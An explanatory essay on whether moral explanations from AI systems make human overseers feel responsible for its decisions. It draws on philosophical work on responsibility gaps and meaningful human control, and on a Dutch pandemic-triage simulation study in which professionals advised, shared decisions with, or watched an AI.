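# Can an AI's moral explanations make people feel responsible for its decisions?

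## What it means to be responsible for an AI's decision

People use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or prepare decisions that may harm someone, such as which patient gets treatment, which defendant is released on bail, or when a car brakes. Institutions usually expect a person to answer for the result, and many appoint an overseer to monitor the system and intervene when needed. Many AI systems also produce explanations of their output, most of them technical. A moral explanation covers what is ethically at stake in the decision and why the system chose as it did. Experiments can test whether such an explanation makes the overseer feel responsible, but only once it is clear what "responsible" means, because philosophers, lawyers and psychologists use the word for several different things.

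A case from emergency medicine helps to separate the different senses of responsibility. Two patients need intensive care, and one bed is free. The situation comes from *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), which describes a simulation of hospital triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, during a pandemic. The details that follow are hypothetical. A nurse works with an AI that applies her answers to a questionnaire about who should have priority when beds run out. She filled it in before her shift and ticked "patients below 60". One patient is a 71-year-old man, who arrived first, and the other is a 44-year-old woman. Both have severe symptoms. The AI assigns the bed to the woman. The nurse has thirty seconds to take over the decision, and she lets it stand. The man goes to a general ward and dies in the night.

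The nurse's responsibility involves four separate questions: whether she understands why the AI chose the woman, whether she feels responsible for the man's death, whether his family or her colleagues would blame her, and whether she must justify the decision to anyone who can do something about it. Answering yes to one does not answer the others. She may be able to recite the AI's rule and still regard the decision as the machine's business, or she may feel responsible for a choice she never understood. The family may blame her for something she had no real chance to prevent, and the hospital may have no procedure for reviewing what she did.

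### Kinds of responsibility

The nurse is causally responsible for the outcome because her questionnaire and her thirty seconds of inaction both contributed to it. The AI is causally responsible too, as is whoever decided how many beds the unit should have. Causal responsibility implies no moral judgment. Backward-looking responsibility is an evaluation of something that has already happened, and it includes blame, praise and liability (the duty to compensate those harmed). Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen. For example, the nurse has a duty to monitor the AI's assignments on her next shift, even if nothing goes wrong that night.

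*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) divides responsibility more finely, into eight notions. Someone may have the obligation to make sure that a person's rights are protected, the task of protecting them, the authority to do so, or the power, meaning the necessary skill. Someone may also have caused the result, deserve blame or praise for it, owe compensation for it, or be answerable, meaning that others can fairly expect a justification. In two surveys of 200 people each, participants read short descriptions of bail decisions, adapted from Florida court data, and judged how far each notion applied to an AI and to a human in the same role. They blamed the two about equally and expected a justification from both, but they gave the human considerably more of the obligation, task, authority and power. So a survey with the single question "who is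 responsible?" could find that people treat AI and humans alike or differently, depending on which sense the respondents have in mind.

The nurse may feel any of these kinds of responsibility herself, or other people may assign it to her. Felt responsibility is a person's sense that a decision and its results are theirs to answer for. Attributed responsibility is the responsibility or blame that other people assign to someone or something. Both are psychological judgments, and both can be mistaken. A nurse may feel guilty over a death that nobody could have prevented, and a family may blame the wrong person. Whether the nurse is actually responsible is a separate moral question that a survey can't answer.

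Accountability depends on institutions. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The forum is whoever the actor answers to, such as a court, a parliament or a hospital's review board. The actor must explain and justify her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and she may face consequences. Most of this is missing if the nurse writes a report that nobody reads, because no one questions her or judges her conduct. She is accountable if the board can question and suspend her, however she feels about the man's death.

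### The responsibility gap

It would be unfair to blame the nurse for something she could neither foresee nor change. Philosophers separate this idea into two conditions for responsibility. The epistemic condition is that the person knew, or could have known, what they were doing and why it mattered morally. The control condition is that they could influence what happened. Matthias (2004) based an influential argument on these conditions in *The responsibility gap*.

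With ordinary machines, the manufacturer and the operator divide responsibility. The manufacturer specifies how the device will behave, usually in an operating manual, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. A person who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode and the user had no control over it. A learning machine complicates this division because it changes its own rules while it runs. Matthias imagines an elevator system in an office tower that adapts to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had altered its parameters since delivery and that nobody could have predicted this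 particular failure, even if a mathematician could prove that waiting times will eventually approach the optimum. If no one had enough control over the machine's action, the result is a responsibility gap, a harm caused by an autonomous system for which no person seems properly responsible.

Matthias considers human supervision as a remedy in the case of a program that detects lung cancer in biopsy images. He rejects it because the program is meant for remote areas without a senior pathologist, and nobody would need it if an expert were present. That objection is weaker now that institutions routinely assign people to oversee AI systems, but his two other objections still apply. Supervision fails when the machine has information that its operator lacks, or when it works too fast for a human to follow. The nurse is present and qualified, but thirty seconds may not be enough for her to find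 out what the AI's decision was based on.

Other philosophers think that Matthias described one problem among several. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four, and all of them could arise on the nurse's ward:

- Everyone who contributed to the man's death, from the software company to the nurse, has a legitimate excuse, so nobody is culpable.
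- The nurse cannot explain the choice to his family, because she cannot see how the system reached it. This is a gap in what they call moral accountability, the everyday expectation that people can give their reasons when asked.
- A public hospital cannot explain the choice to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor owns the software and will not disclose how it works. Here the gap is in public accountability, in Bovens's sense.
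- The people who design or use the system are not sufficiently aware of their duties towards those it affects, or lack the ability or the motivation to act on them. This is the gap in active responsibility, which is forward-looking.

All of this can happen without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies spread decisions over so many people that no individual is clearly at fault, and political theorists described this "problem of many hands" long before Matthias wrote. The AI in the triage simulation did not learn either, since it was a fixed set of rules.

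Some philosophers see no special problem. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss at length, point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society accepts this as long as the builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that the standard of reasonable care is settled for bridges, but lawyers are still arguing about what it should be for AI. The comparison with bridges has some force when it comes to culpability, since some deaths on an overfull ward will be nobody's fault. It does much less to resolve the gap in active responsibility, because a nurse who feels no duty to watch what the AI does endangers her patients whether or not anyone deserves blame afterwards.

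### Meaningful human control

If a person's mere presence does not close the gap, closing it must depend on how that person relates to the system. In the debate over autonomous weapons, campaigners and diplomats demanded "meaningful human control", a phrase that won wide agreement before anyone had worked out what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being "in the loop" is not enough, since a person whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is also in the loop. Even a person with real causal power may lack meaningful control if she cannot judge what the system is capable of. They adapt the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, on which a person controls an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the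 person's own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently in the right way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by reacting to the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf. A triage AI could likewise have a flawless record while responding to equally irrelevant features. The condition does not specify whose reasons count. In the nurse's case, they might be her own, the hospital's or the legislature's. Nor does meeting the condition guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly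 uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it, and is plainly culpable for that reason.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly direct moral reactions such as blame at them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody meets the condition, because the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen on the ward in the triage simulation, where the autonomous AI gave the bed to the first of two patients with equal scores. The engineers might know about this rule but think that the nurse answers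 for assignments, while the nurse accepts that responsibility but has never heard of the rule.

On this account, control can depend on feeling responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that commanders may lack meaningful control if they do not perceive the system's actions as theirs, however strict their legal duties. An explanation could clearly help provide the knowledge that tracing requires, for instance by telling the nurse about the rule for equal scores. Whether the explanation would also make her see the assignment as her own is much less clear.

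### What an explanation can contain

That may depend on what the explanation is about. Van der Waa and colleagues used three types in their simulation. A confidence explanation shows the overseer how confident the system is, based, for example, on how often it was right in similar situations. A feature explanation shows which inputs most influenced the AI's output. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons for choosing one option over another, which is easiest when there are only two, as with two patients and one bed.

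Two further types address the ethics of the decision more directly. A consequence explanation describes the possible good and bad results of each available option. (Van der Waa and colleagues also propose a "consequential" explanation, but theirs is a forecast of what the overseer's own intervention would change.) A reason explanation gives the considerations that favor the AI's choice, in a form that a person can accept or reject. Below, "moral context" means what is ethically at stake in a decision: who may be harmed or helped, and which values conflict.

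| Type | Sample sentence for the nurse | Moral context |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "In 87 of 100 similar cases this kind of assignment was correct." | None |
| Feature | "Severity of symptoms and age weighed most." | A hint, for a reader who knows that age is a disputed criterion |
| Contrastive | "The woman gets the bed rather than the man because she is below 60." | Depends on the difference given; here, that age decided between them |
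| Consequence | "With the bed, her chance of survival is 80%, without it 40%. For him the figures are 60% and 30%." | Who may be harmed under each option |
| Reason | "She should have the bed because she has more years of life to lose, and this outweighs his having arrived first." | Which values conflict, and how the AI ranks them |

The boundaries between these types are not sharp, and a real system could combine several in one message. A feature explanation can be morally important to someone who already has moral standards to judge it by. Van der Waa and colleagues give the example of an AI that favours patients because of their marital status when the ethical guidelines forbid it. A list of features would expose the problem to a reader who knows the guidelines but, as they note, would not explain why a feature was important. The nurse learns more from the consequence sentence, which shows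 that either choice puts somebody's life at greater risk, but she still has to weigh those risks herself. The reason sentence gives her a claim she can disagree with. She may think that years of life should not count, or that arriving first should count for more.

A well-formed reason can also be false. If the AI had picked the first name on its list but cited years of life, the nurse would be asked to endorse a reason that played no part in the decision. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore require explanations to accurately reflect the system's reasoning, and warn that even feature explanations can be unreliable, misleading or open to manipulation.

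### Measuring understanding and responsibility

Researchers mostly measure how an explanation affects overseers with comprehension questions, self-ratings and counts of how often they take a decision away from the AI.

A comprehension question has a right answer. One could ask the nurse whether the AI would still have chosen the woman if the man had been 58. If she believes that the AI always prefers the younger patient, she will say yes. That is wrong, because the threshold in her own questionnaire was 60, so the two patients would have had equal scores and the man, who came first, would have got the bed. Correct answers to such questions are evidence that she understands the rule. They do not show whether she noticed a moral conflict, which needs its own question, or whether she regards the decision as hers. Many studies do not test comprehension and instead ask people how well they understood.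 Van der Waa and colleagues, for example, used statements such as "I understood the explanations well", which people can agree with even if they misunderstood.

Self-ratings are the most direct way to measure felt responsibility, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the triage study, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they "felt responsible for the well-being of patients". A nurse might agree strongly because caring for patients is her profession, and still think that assigning the bed was the AI's decision. The item also does not distinguish a duty to look after patients from readiness to take the blame if one dies. People may also report the feeling they think a good professional should have. Van der Waa and colleagues treated their ratings cautiously and used them mainly as starting points for interviews.

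In a takeover, an overseer takes a decision away from the AI and makes it themselves. Takeovers are observable behavior, so counting them avoids the problems of self-report, but it doesn't reveal the overseer's motive. The nurse may take over because she feels that the choice should be hers, because she distrusts the software, or because she disagrees about this one patient. Letting the AI proceed is just as ambiguous, since she may have checked the assignment and accepted it as her own, or she may not have looked. One participant in the triage study deliberately left patients with the AI so that they would get care sooner, and a count of takeovers would have misclassified that choice as passivity. The measure also requires a system that lets overseers take over and gives them time to do so.

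All three measures are about the overseer. To learn whether others would blame her, researchers have to ask those others, usually with written scenarios like the ones Lima and colleagues used. A questionnaire about feelings cannot detect her accountability. For that, researchers have to find out who may question her and what those people can do if her answer does not satisfy them.

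## Why a responsible person needs the AI's reasons

If the nurse doesn't know the AI's reasons, she can't tell the dead man's family why it gave the bed to the woman. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is often wrong to hold people responsible for following a recommendation they had no way to understand. They reason that some AI-supported decisions need a person who is directly responsible for them, and that nobody is responsible for a decision without sufficient knowledge of it. An overseer often gets that knowledge only from an explanation of the system's recommendation, and they argue that an explanation in terms of reasons provides it best.

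Baum and colleagues call a person responsible if praise or blame would be fitting. They also call this accountability, but it doesn't require a forum in Bovens's sense, only that anger at the person would be appropriate. In their example, Herbert is a human resources manager whose company is filling an important management position, and April, a Black woman, is one of the applicants. If a fully automated system ranks her last because of her race and gender, no person excluded her, so there is nobody to blame. They give two reasons to avoid this outcome. A manager who can fittingly be blamed has an incentive to decide carefully. April also deserves someone who will admit the wrong and make amends because, unlike a victim of a natural disaster, she was harmed by a system that people built and used.

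The developers, or whoever bought the system, would be responsible indirectly, for an earlier failure that led to the harm, such as careless testing. But there may have been no such failure. Developers often can't test for a bias because their data doesn't record the characteristic in question, and even the least biased system possible may treat a few applicants unfairly. Baum and colleagues therefore want Herbert to make the final decision after seeing the system's recommendation. They allow exceptions for very low stakes and for extreme time pressure, as when a self-driving car has no time to hand over to its driver. The nurse, who has only thirty seconds, is a borderline case.

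To be responsible for the decision, Herbert must meet the epistemic condition as well as have authority over the decision. In Baum and colleagues' version of the condition, a person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know that the relevant descriptions apply to it. They give the example of someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable combination of circumstances, electrocutes her neighbor. Her action can be described as flipping a switch, turning on the light, or electrocuting the neighbor. She could not have known that the last description was true, so she is not to blame for the death. Baum and colleagues leave open which descriptions are relevant, but suggest that a person's professional role helps to determine this.

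Herbert can fail this condition even when he does his job conscientiously. Suppose he rejects April because an accredited system recommended it, and the system is biased against Black women. He knows that he is rejecting an applicant, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. His ignorance is not his fault, since he had good grounds to trust the accreditation. An explanation could help him detect the bias. If the system used April's race directly, he would see it. If it relied on her college, her hobbies and her zip code, he might notice that the college is historically Black and the neighborhood mostly Black, and he could check how the system rated similar candidates. The explanation helps only if he knows that hiring software can discriminate in these ways. Baum and colleagues suggest that if nobody taught him this, the blame may lie with whoever should have.

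### When Herbert and the system disagree

The lack of an explanation is most harmful when the person and the system disagree. In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the ten best applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the system does not. She has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a useful foreign language and has worked abroad. These reasons are good but not conclusive, and Herbert would reconsider if someone better informed disagreed.

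Herbert can't tell from the ranking alone whether the system has a bug or a bias, or whether it has detected something he missed. He can keep April or drop her, but either choice would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues point out that he would face the same uncertainty if he wanted to harm the company by picking an unsuitable candidate. A track record sometimes helps, because Herbert can follow the system if it has been right far more often than he has. But the two records may be equally good, and in hiring it is hard to establish a record at all.

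Suppose the system recommended against April because people with her combination of qualifications tend to leave soon for better jobs. A feature list would show Herbert that her grades, languages and work abroad counted most. He admires these qualities, so the list would puzzle him, and he might suspect a bug. A list with plus and minus signs would show him that they counted against her, but not why. If he knew the reason, he could look up how long earlier recruits stayed, ask April about her plans, or decide that the company should not penalize people for having other options.

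To resolve a disagreement with the system, Herbert has to find out what it is about. If it concerns a fact, such as whether April has more work experience than the others, he can reread her application. But he and the system may agree on the facts and differ over whether a fact counts for or against hiring her, how much it counts, or whether it cancels another reason. In an example from Baum and colleagues, Herbert and the system both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. In the system's assessment, the bribe cancels the value of the degree and also counts against April, as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who has low moral character in this version, agrees about the degree but thinks the bribe counts in her favor, because a rich and well-connected family could be useful to the company.

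A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the output. In this case, the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. Herbert could not tell from this whether the bribe had only cancelled the degree's weight in her favour or had also counted against her. A good reason explanation would settle this by giving the most important considerations, how strongly each one counted, and which of them cancelled or weakened others. Herbert might then follow the system, or he might overrule it for the sake of the family's connections. Either way, he would know what he was doing and be responsible for it, so he could properly be blamed if he chose badly.

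Baum and colleagues argue that such disagreements, even if rare, are the reason to combine a human with a system, because the company could do without one of them if the two always agreed. This slightly overstates the case. Agreement between two independent judgments is evidence that both are right, and a system that sorts a thousand applications saves time even if Herbert would have picked the same people.

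It is also doubtful that Herbert's ignorance fully excuses him. When the explanation mentions April's zip code, Baum and colleagues think it is enough that he can know his decision "may very well be discriminatory". In the disagreement case he already has a weaker form of that suspicion, because he knows that accredited systems can have hidden biases. If he follows the unexplained ranking anyway, April could reasonably blame him for putting her at risk, as a patient could blame a doctor who prescribed a drug without knowing what was in it. That is a less serious charge than discrimination, and Herbert could answer that nobody gave him the means to do better, but he would lose that excuse if he had an explanation.

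### Fair blame and felt responsibility

The argument is about when someone can properly be held responsible, and it does not show that the person will feel responsible. The epistemic condition requires only that Herbert be able to know what he is doing. If the explanation is on his screen and he clicks past it, he could have known that he was discriminating, so April can justly blame him even though the explanation had no effect on his mind. Conversely, the woman who flipped the light switch may feel terrible for years without being to blame.

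Baum and colleagues come closest to a psychological claim when they say that the prospect of blame will make Herbert more diligent. This is plausible, but people can be careful to stay out of trouble and still regard a decision as the software's. Whether an explanation leads overseers to see the decision as their own is an empirical question that analyzing the conditions for blame can't answer.

### Robbins's catch-22

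Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, doubts that explanations help even with proper responsibility. He agrees that their purpose is to let a human accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. To do that, the human must be able to tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. For example, a loan officer should throw out a rejection made because the applicant is short and lives in a neighborhood of mostly dark-skinned people, but she can endorse an approval based on low debts relative to savings and a high income relative to rent. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, Robbins argues, it can write them into an ordinary program whose rules anyone can inspect, and doesn't need machine learning. He calls this a catch-22 and concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

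People who can judge a reason often could not have written the rule, although the objection assumes they could. They regularly recognize a bad argument without being able to list all the good ones in advance. Herbert knows that good grades count in favor of an applicant and that a likely early departure counts against one. He could not have inferred from this that people with April's qualifications tend to leave early, or how much that should matter compared with her experience.

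Robbins anticipates part of this reply. He grants that an explanation might reveal a consideration nobody had thought of, for instance that a certain eye color indicates a disease. He says researchers should then test the connection and, if it holds, program it into a conventional system. This works better for diagnosis than for hiring, where the importance of a fact can change from one job to the next and a fixed rule would need many exceptions. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* bases a qualified case for explanation on the needs of the people who make the decisions, whereas Robbins focuses on the decisions themselves.

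Robbins (2025) develops the objection in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it is right, so the doctor has no ethical need for the program's reasons. No such test exists for whether Herbert chose the best applicant, or whether the nurse's bed went to the right patient. People have to judge these decisions by the considerations behind them, so an explanation should be most valuable here, but Robbins thinks it still fails. When a member of a hiring committee proposes a criterion, the others will ask why it matters, and software that only points to a feature doesn't explain why that feature matters.

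This objection is strong against feature lists but weaker against reason explanations, which are supposed to include the case for the choice, so that a committee could discuss them as it would a colleague's argument. Robbins also objects to both kinds of explanation because machine learning is useful for finding patterns that people can't put into words, so nobody can check how well an explanation in words captures those patterns.

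### Reasons that motivate and reasons that justify

Even an accurate explanation of a decision may fail to justify it. Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, the consideration on which someone acts, from a normative reason, a fact that counts in favor of the action. Robbins gives the example of a chess player who makes a move because it will make the board look more balanced. That reason explains the move but doesn't justify it, even if the move happens to be the best one available.

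*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes Alida, who takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. She has a motivating reason to take it, but if the day stays dry, she has no normative reason. She could also be wrong about what the weather gives her reason to do. Herbert and the system can likewise be wrong about the facts or about what those facts give them reason to do.

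Veluwenkamp argues that responsibility depends on responding to normative reasons, which are good reasons for acting or not acting. An addict's motivating reason for taking a drug is her desire for a high and her belief that the drug will produce it. She is not responsible, because she cannot act on the good reasons for stopping and so lacks control. Veluwenkamp directs this argument at the theory of meaningful human control, which other writers had interpreted as requiring systems to respond to people's intentions and plans. But it also creates a difficulty for Baum and colleagues, who want explanations to state the system's motivating reasons. If Veluwenkamp is right, learning what moved the system may not help Herbert.

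Herbert has to examine the system's reason himself. Baum and colleagues choose motivating reasons because systems make mistakes, and an explanation that mentioned only good reasons would hide those mistakes. If the system rejected April for lack of experience and her application shows ten years of it, Herbert learns that the system's reason is false and can respond to the facts instead. So the argument works only if the person examines the system's reason rather than accepting it because it sounds sensible.

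Examining the reasons may not settle the decision because, as Kozlovski points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), reasons do not always favor a single option. The nurse may know that the woman has more years of life ahead of her and that the man came first, and find that neither consideration outweighs the other. An explanation could show her what she is choosing between, but she would still have to choose.

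Brand argues in *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI* that explanation matters because it lets people justify what they do in morally important situations. Being able to justify an action helps make a person responsible for it, and this responsibility gives the person meaningful control. Baum and colleagues look at what Herbert could know when he decided, while Brand looks at what he could say in defense of the decision. The two are closely related because, as Baum and colleagues note, once Herbert has weighed the system's reasons, he can also explain why he thought the decision was right.

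Brand goes further and says that meaningful human control requires explainable AI. This seems too strong as a general claim. If Herbert has conclusive reasons of his own for hiring April, he can justify hiring her without knowing why the system preferred others. He needs the system's reasons when, without them, his only defense would be that the computer recommended his choice.

### Whether an AI has reasons at all

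An AI's output may have no reason behind it to explain. Veluwenkamp follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in treating a motivating reason as a belief paired with a desire. On that account, a hiring system without beliefs or desires has no motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a system's reason functionally, as information that plays a certain role in determining its output. The system does not have to be aware of anything. If it reliably produces certain recommendations from certain inputs, they are willing to call this reasoning, in a deliberately thin sense.

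Baum and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to apply to neural networks. A network may have learned its task without anything inside it that resembles a decision process, much as people can have a skill they are unable to describe. Or it may contain such a process, but one that is spread over so many artificial neurons that nobody can find it, or that is too complicated for a human to understand. They propose that engineers build a simpler model that gives roughly the same recommendations in similar cases, and attribute reasons to that model. An existing tool called LIME does something similar for features. It imitates a complex system in the neighborhood of one particular output and highlights the inputs that mattered most. With the classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind them, LIME would highlight the snow, and the user could see that this was a bad reason. Baum and colleagues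 add that the reasons people give for their own actions are often simplifications too.

Robbins compares this method to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, without speaking to its members. The comparison is a little unfair, because researchers can test their guess about software by giving it slightly altered applications and watching what happens. Such tests would show whether the guess predicts the software's choices, but not whether it describes how the software made them, which is a separate problem for any explanation that an institution wants to rely on.

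Under the functional definition, a moral explanation may also give a reason that isn't the AI's. The nurse's triage AI gave priority to patients below 60. The woman's age helped determine the output, so it counts as the system's reason in the thin sense. The years of life she has left to lose didn't help determine it, because nothing in the system represents them. The nurse may have had those years in mind when she ticked that box before her shift, and if so, the moral reason for the AI's choice is the nurse's.

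## Understanding an AI without feeling responsible for it

A nurse may not feel responsible for an AI's choice even when the moral reason for it was her own. Van der Waa and colleagues came close to testing this with seven Dutch health professionals. In the last round of their triage simulation, an AI decided every case using values the professional had stated beforehand. Several said they understood how it decided, yet they felt less responsible for the patients than in the two earlier rounds, when they made some or all of the decisions with an AI's help. The study was small and exploratory, and its design allows other interpretations.

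### Three ways to share the decisions

The sessions took place in November 2020. Four of the professionals had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in hospitals. Each spent about two hours with an interviewer and played the doctor in an emergency unit during a pandemic. In every round, 16 fictitious patients arrived, and each had to go to intensive care, to a general ward or home. The screen showed each patient's symptom severity, fitness, age, profession and family situation. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited, so a slow decision could also do harm.

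The professionals worked with a version of the real Dutch guidelines for such a crisis, which included both medical and non-medical criteria. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), who later repeated the simulation with different participants, give the example of a health worker infected on duty, who had a stronger claim to care than a similar patient with another job. Where the guidelines gave no answer, the professionals were to follow their own moral values.

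After a practice round without an AI, every professional used the same three designs in the same order. In the first, the AI advised and the professional made all the decisions. The AI showed each patient's chances of survival at every level of care, recommended a level, and gave confidence, feature and contrastive explanations. The feature explanation listed the five patient characteristics that had mattered most, and the contrastive explanation was meant for professionals who were about to go against the advice.

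In the second design, the AI divided the patients between itself and the professional. It was supposed to keep the routine cases and hand over the morally difficult ones, such as when two patients had equal scores and only one bed was free. The AI gave the professional a contrastive explanation of why a case did or did not require a moral judgment, and a feature explanation of what its intended decision was based on. The professional could overrule the division for any patient.

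In the third round, the AI decided every case by itself after a fixed wait. The professional watched and could ask for a feature explanation, but could not intervene. Their only influence came from a questionnaire about their values, which they had filled in before the second round and the AI used in both the second and third. The professional was meant to learn from watching the AI and adjust their answers for the next time.

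| Design | Explanations | What the professional could do | Average agreement with "I felt responsible for the well-being of patients" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Confidence, feature, contrastive | Make every decision | 4.58 of 5 |
| AI divides the patients | Contrastive for the division, feature for the AI's own decisions | Decide some cases and overrule the division | 4.16 of 5 |
| AI decides alone | Feature | Watch, and set the values beforehand | Lowest of the three, but no average published |

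### How the AI scored a patient

In the second and third rounds, the AI followed a rule simple enough to work out on paper. A patient started with 3 points for severe symptoms, 2 for average symptoms or 1 for mild ones. In a questionnaire, the professional indicated whether age, profession, gender and family situation should affect a patient's priority, and in which direction. For each characteristic that the professional said should matter, patients in the group given priority gained 0.25 points and all others lost 0.25. The remaining characteristics had no effect. Patients with 2.5 points or more went to intensive care, other patients with at least 1.5 went to the ward, and the rest went home.

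Suppose a professional gave priority to patients below 60, to medical workers and to people with children, and did not want gender to count. A 45-year-old doctor with two children arrives with average symptoms. She matches all three priorities, so her score is:

2 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.75

Her score passes the threshold of 2.5, so the AI sends her to intensive care. Her symptoms alone would have scored 2, and she would have gone to the ward. The professional could see exactly how their own values changed the outcome, which is more than most explanations offer. Baum and colleagues wanted Herbert to know which considerations counted, in which direction and how strongly. The professional could know all of this and had also chosen the direction.

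But the researchers, not the professional, had set the size of the bonus and the thresholds. With the same answers, a 70-year-old retired teacher with no children and severe symptoms would score 3 − 0.75 = 2.25 and go to the ward, although he is more seriously ill than the doctor. Someone who ticked the three boxes to settle ties between equally sick patients might be appalled by this result, and could reasonably say that the researchers had more influence on it than the person ticking the boxes.

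### What the professionals felt responsible for

When the AI advised, four of the seven professionals gave the highest rating for responsibility and the other three gave the next highest. They liked this design best, and one explained that the AI supplied the calculations while the human "could make the actual moral decision".

The average fell to 4.16 when the AI divided the patients. One professional missed this round for technical reasons, so the drop amounts to two or three rating points in total among six people, which would mean little by itself. But in the interviews, the professionals said they did not feel responsible for the AI's decisions in this round, even though their ratings for the patients' well-being were still high. The ratings could not show this because they were about the patients, not the AI's decisions.

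The professionals felt least responsible when the AI decided alone. Three of them said that they understood its reasoning, and two said that it had kept to the values they had given it. One pointed out that this did not mean always agreeing with its decisions. Another saw no teamwork in this design and complained, "I don't play a role in the decision making process". Strictly speaking, that person did play a role, because the AI was applying their questionnaire answers, but none of the seven felt that the questionnaire had given them any control. The researchers had also told them to stay critical because they would be held responsible for the AI's behavior, but this did not help much.

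Understanding the AI even led some professionals to pay less attention to it. In the second round, all of them trusted the AI with its patients, mostly because they understood and accepted how it had divided them. Two noticed that it was following their values, concluded that they could safely leave its patients to it, and concentrated on their own. That may be sensible with a reliable assistant, but it is the opposite of taking responsibility for its decisions. The others tried to monitor the AI's patients and found it exhausting. They did so for a practical reason, because they could no longer give an intensive-care bed to someone else once the AI had filled it.

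Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible for an AI's decisions to the extent that they are involved in them. They also see a practical danger in the third design, because an overseer who does not feel responsible has little motivation to exercise control. Four of the professionals partly supported this by saying they did not feel motivated to supervise the AI, although they blamed the stress and the speed at which patients arrived.

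### Useful explanations that hardly anyone read

The professionals rarely looked at the explanations during the task. They felt they had no time, and one complained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". Several would have preferred pictures to text. Afterwards, all seven said the explanations were useful, but their usefulness ratings were more modest, averaging 3.38 out of 5 for the first round, not far above neutral.

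Professionals who asked for an explanation usually did so because the AI's decision differed from the one they had in mind. In the third round, for instance, five said they read explanations, two of them only when they disagreed with the AI. This fits Baum and colleagues' view that people most need a system's reasons when they disagree with it.

A disagreement could also have the opposite effect. In the first round, when the AI's advice differed from their own opinion, many of the professionals took this as a sign that they should change their decision. They assumed the advice reflected what doctors generally do, and one remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best". Another ignored the explanations for the same reason. In fact, the advice was based on the answers of ten people without medical expertise. The researchers had asked them what care they would give each patient if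 there were no shortage of beds. The AI recommended their most frequent answer, or the next most frequent if no bed for that kind of care was free.

None of the three types of explanation is designed to show where advice comes from, so reading them more carefully might not have corrected the mistake. The mistake is also a reason to be cautious about the professionals' claims that they understood the AI. The third round's AI was easier to understand because it followed the professional's own priorities, but nobody checked whether the professionals could have predicted that the doctor with average symptoms would get intensive care and the teacher with severe symptoms would not.

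Any understanding participants had in the third round probably came less from the explanations than from remembering their own answers and watching what the AI did. They said they learned more from observing it than from reading. The study therefore can't show whether people who take in an explanation feel more responsible as a result. It also had no round in which the same AI worked without explanations, and the types of explanation changed together with the division of work. It does describe a handful of people who had supplied an AI's values and said they understood it, but still did not regard its decisions as their own.

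### Other possible causes of the drop

The AI always decided alone in the last round, when the professionals had already been through 48 patients and may have been tired or bored. They had also just used a system that they could overrule, so losing that power may have bothered them more than never having had it. They were also under severe pressure. They rated the simulation as fairly realistic, at about 76 out of 100, but two of them thought the patients arrived too fast. An overseer with ten minutes per case might read the explanations and feel differently about the decisions. All of the AIs followed simple fixed rules, so we can learn little from the study about systems whose reasoning is harder to follow.

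Van den Bosch and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2021 with 21 people who had no medical background, this time presenting the three designs in random order. They combined the question about responsibility with three others into a measure of "moral load", the effort of considering and applying moral principles. Moral load was significantly lower when the AI decided alone than in each of the other conditions. It did not differ significantly between the AI that advised and the AI that divided the patients, which is another reason to give little weight to the drop from 4.58 to 4.16.

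This result gives the earlier finding limited support and does not clearly rule out the fixed order as the cause, because Van den Bosch and colleagues report only the combined measure. The other three questions asked whether participants had to choose when the guidelines were inconclusive, made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, and felt uncomfortable with some of their choices. Someone who watches an AI decide every case makes no such choices, and so will tend to disagree however responsible they feel.

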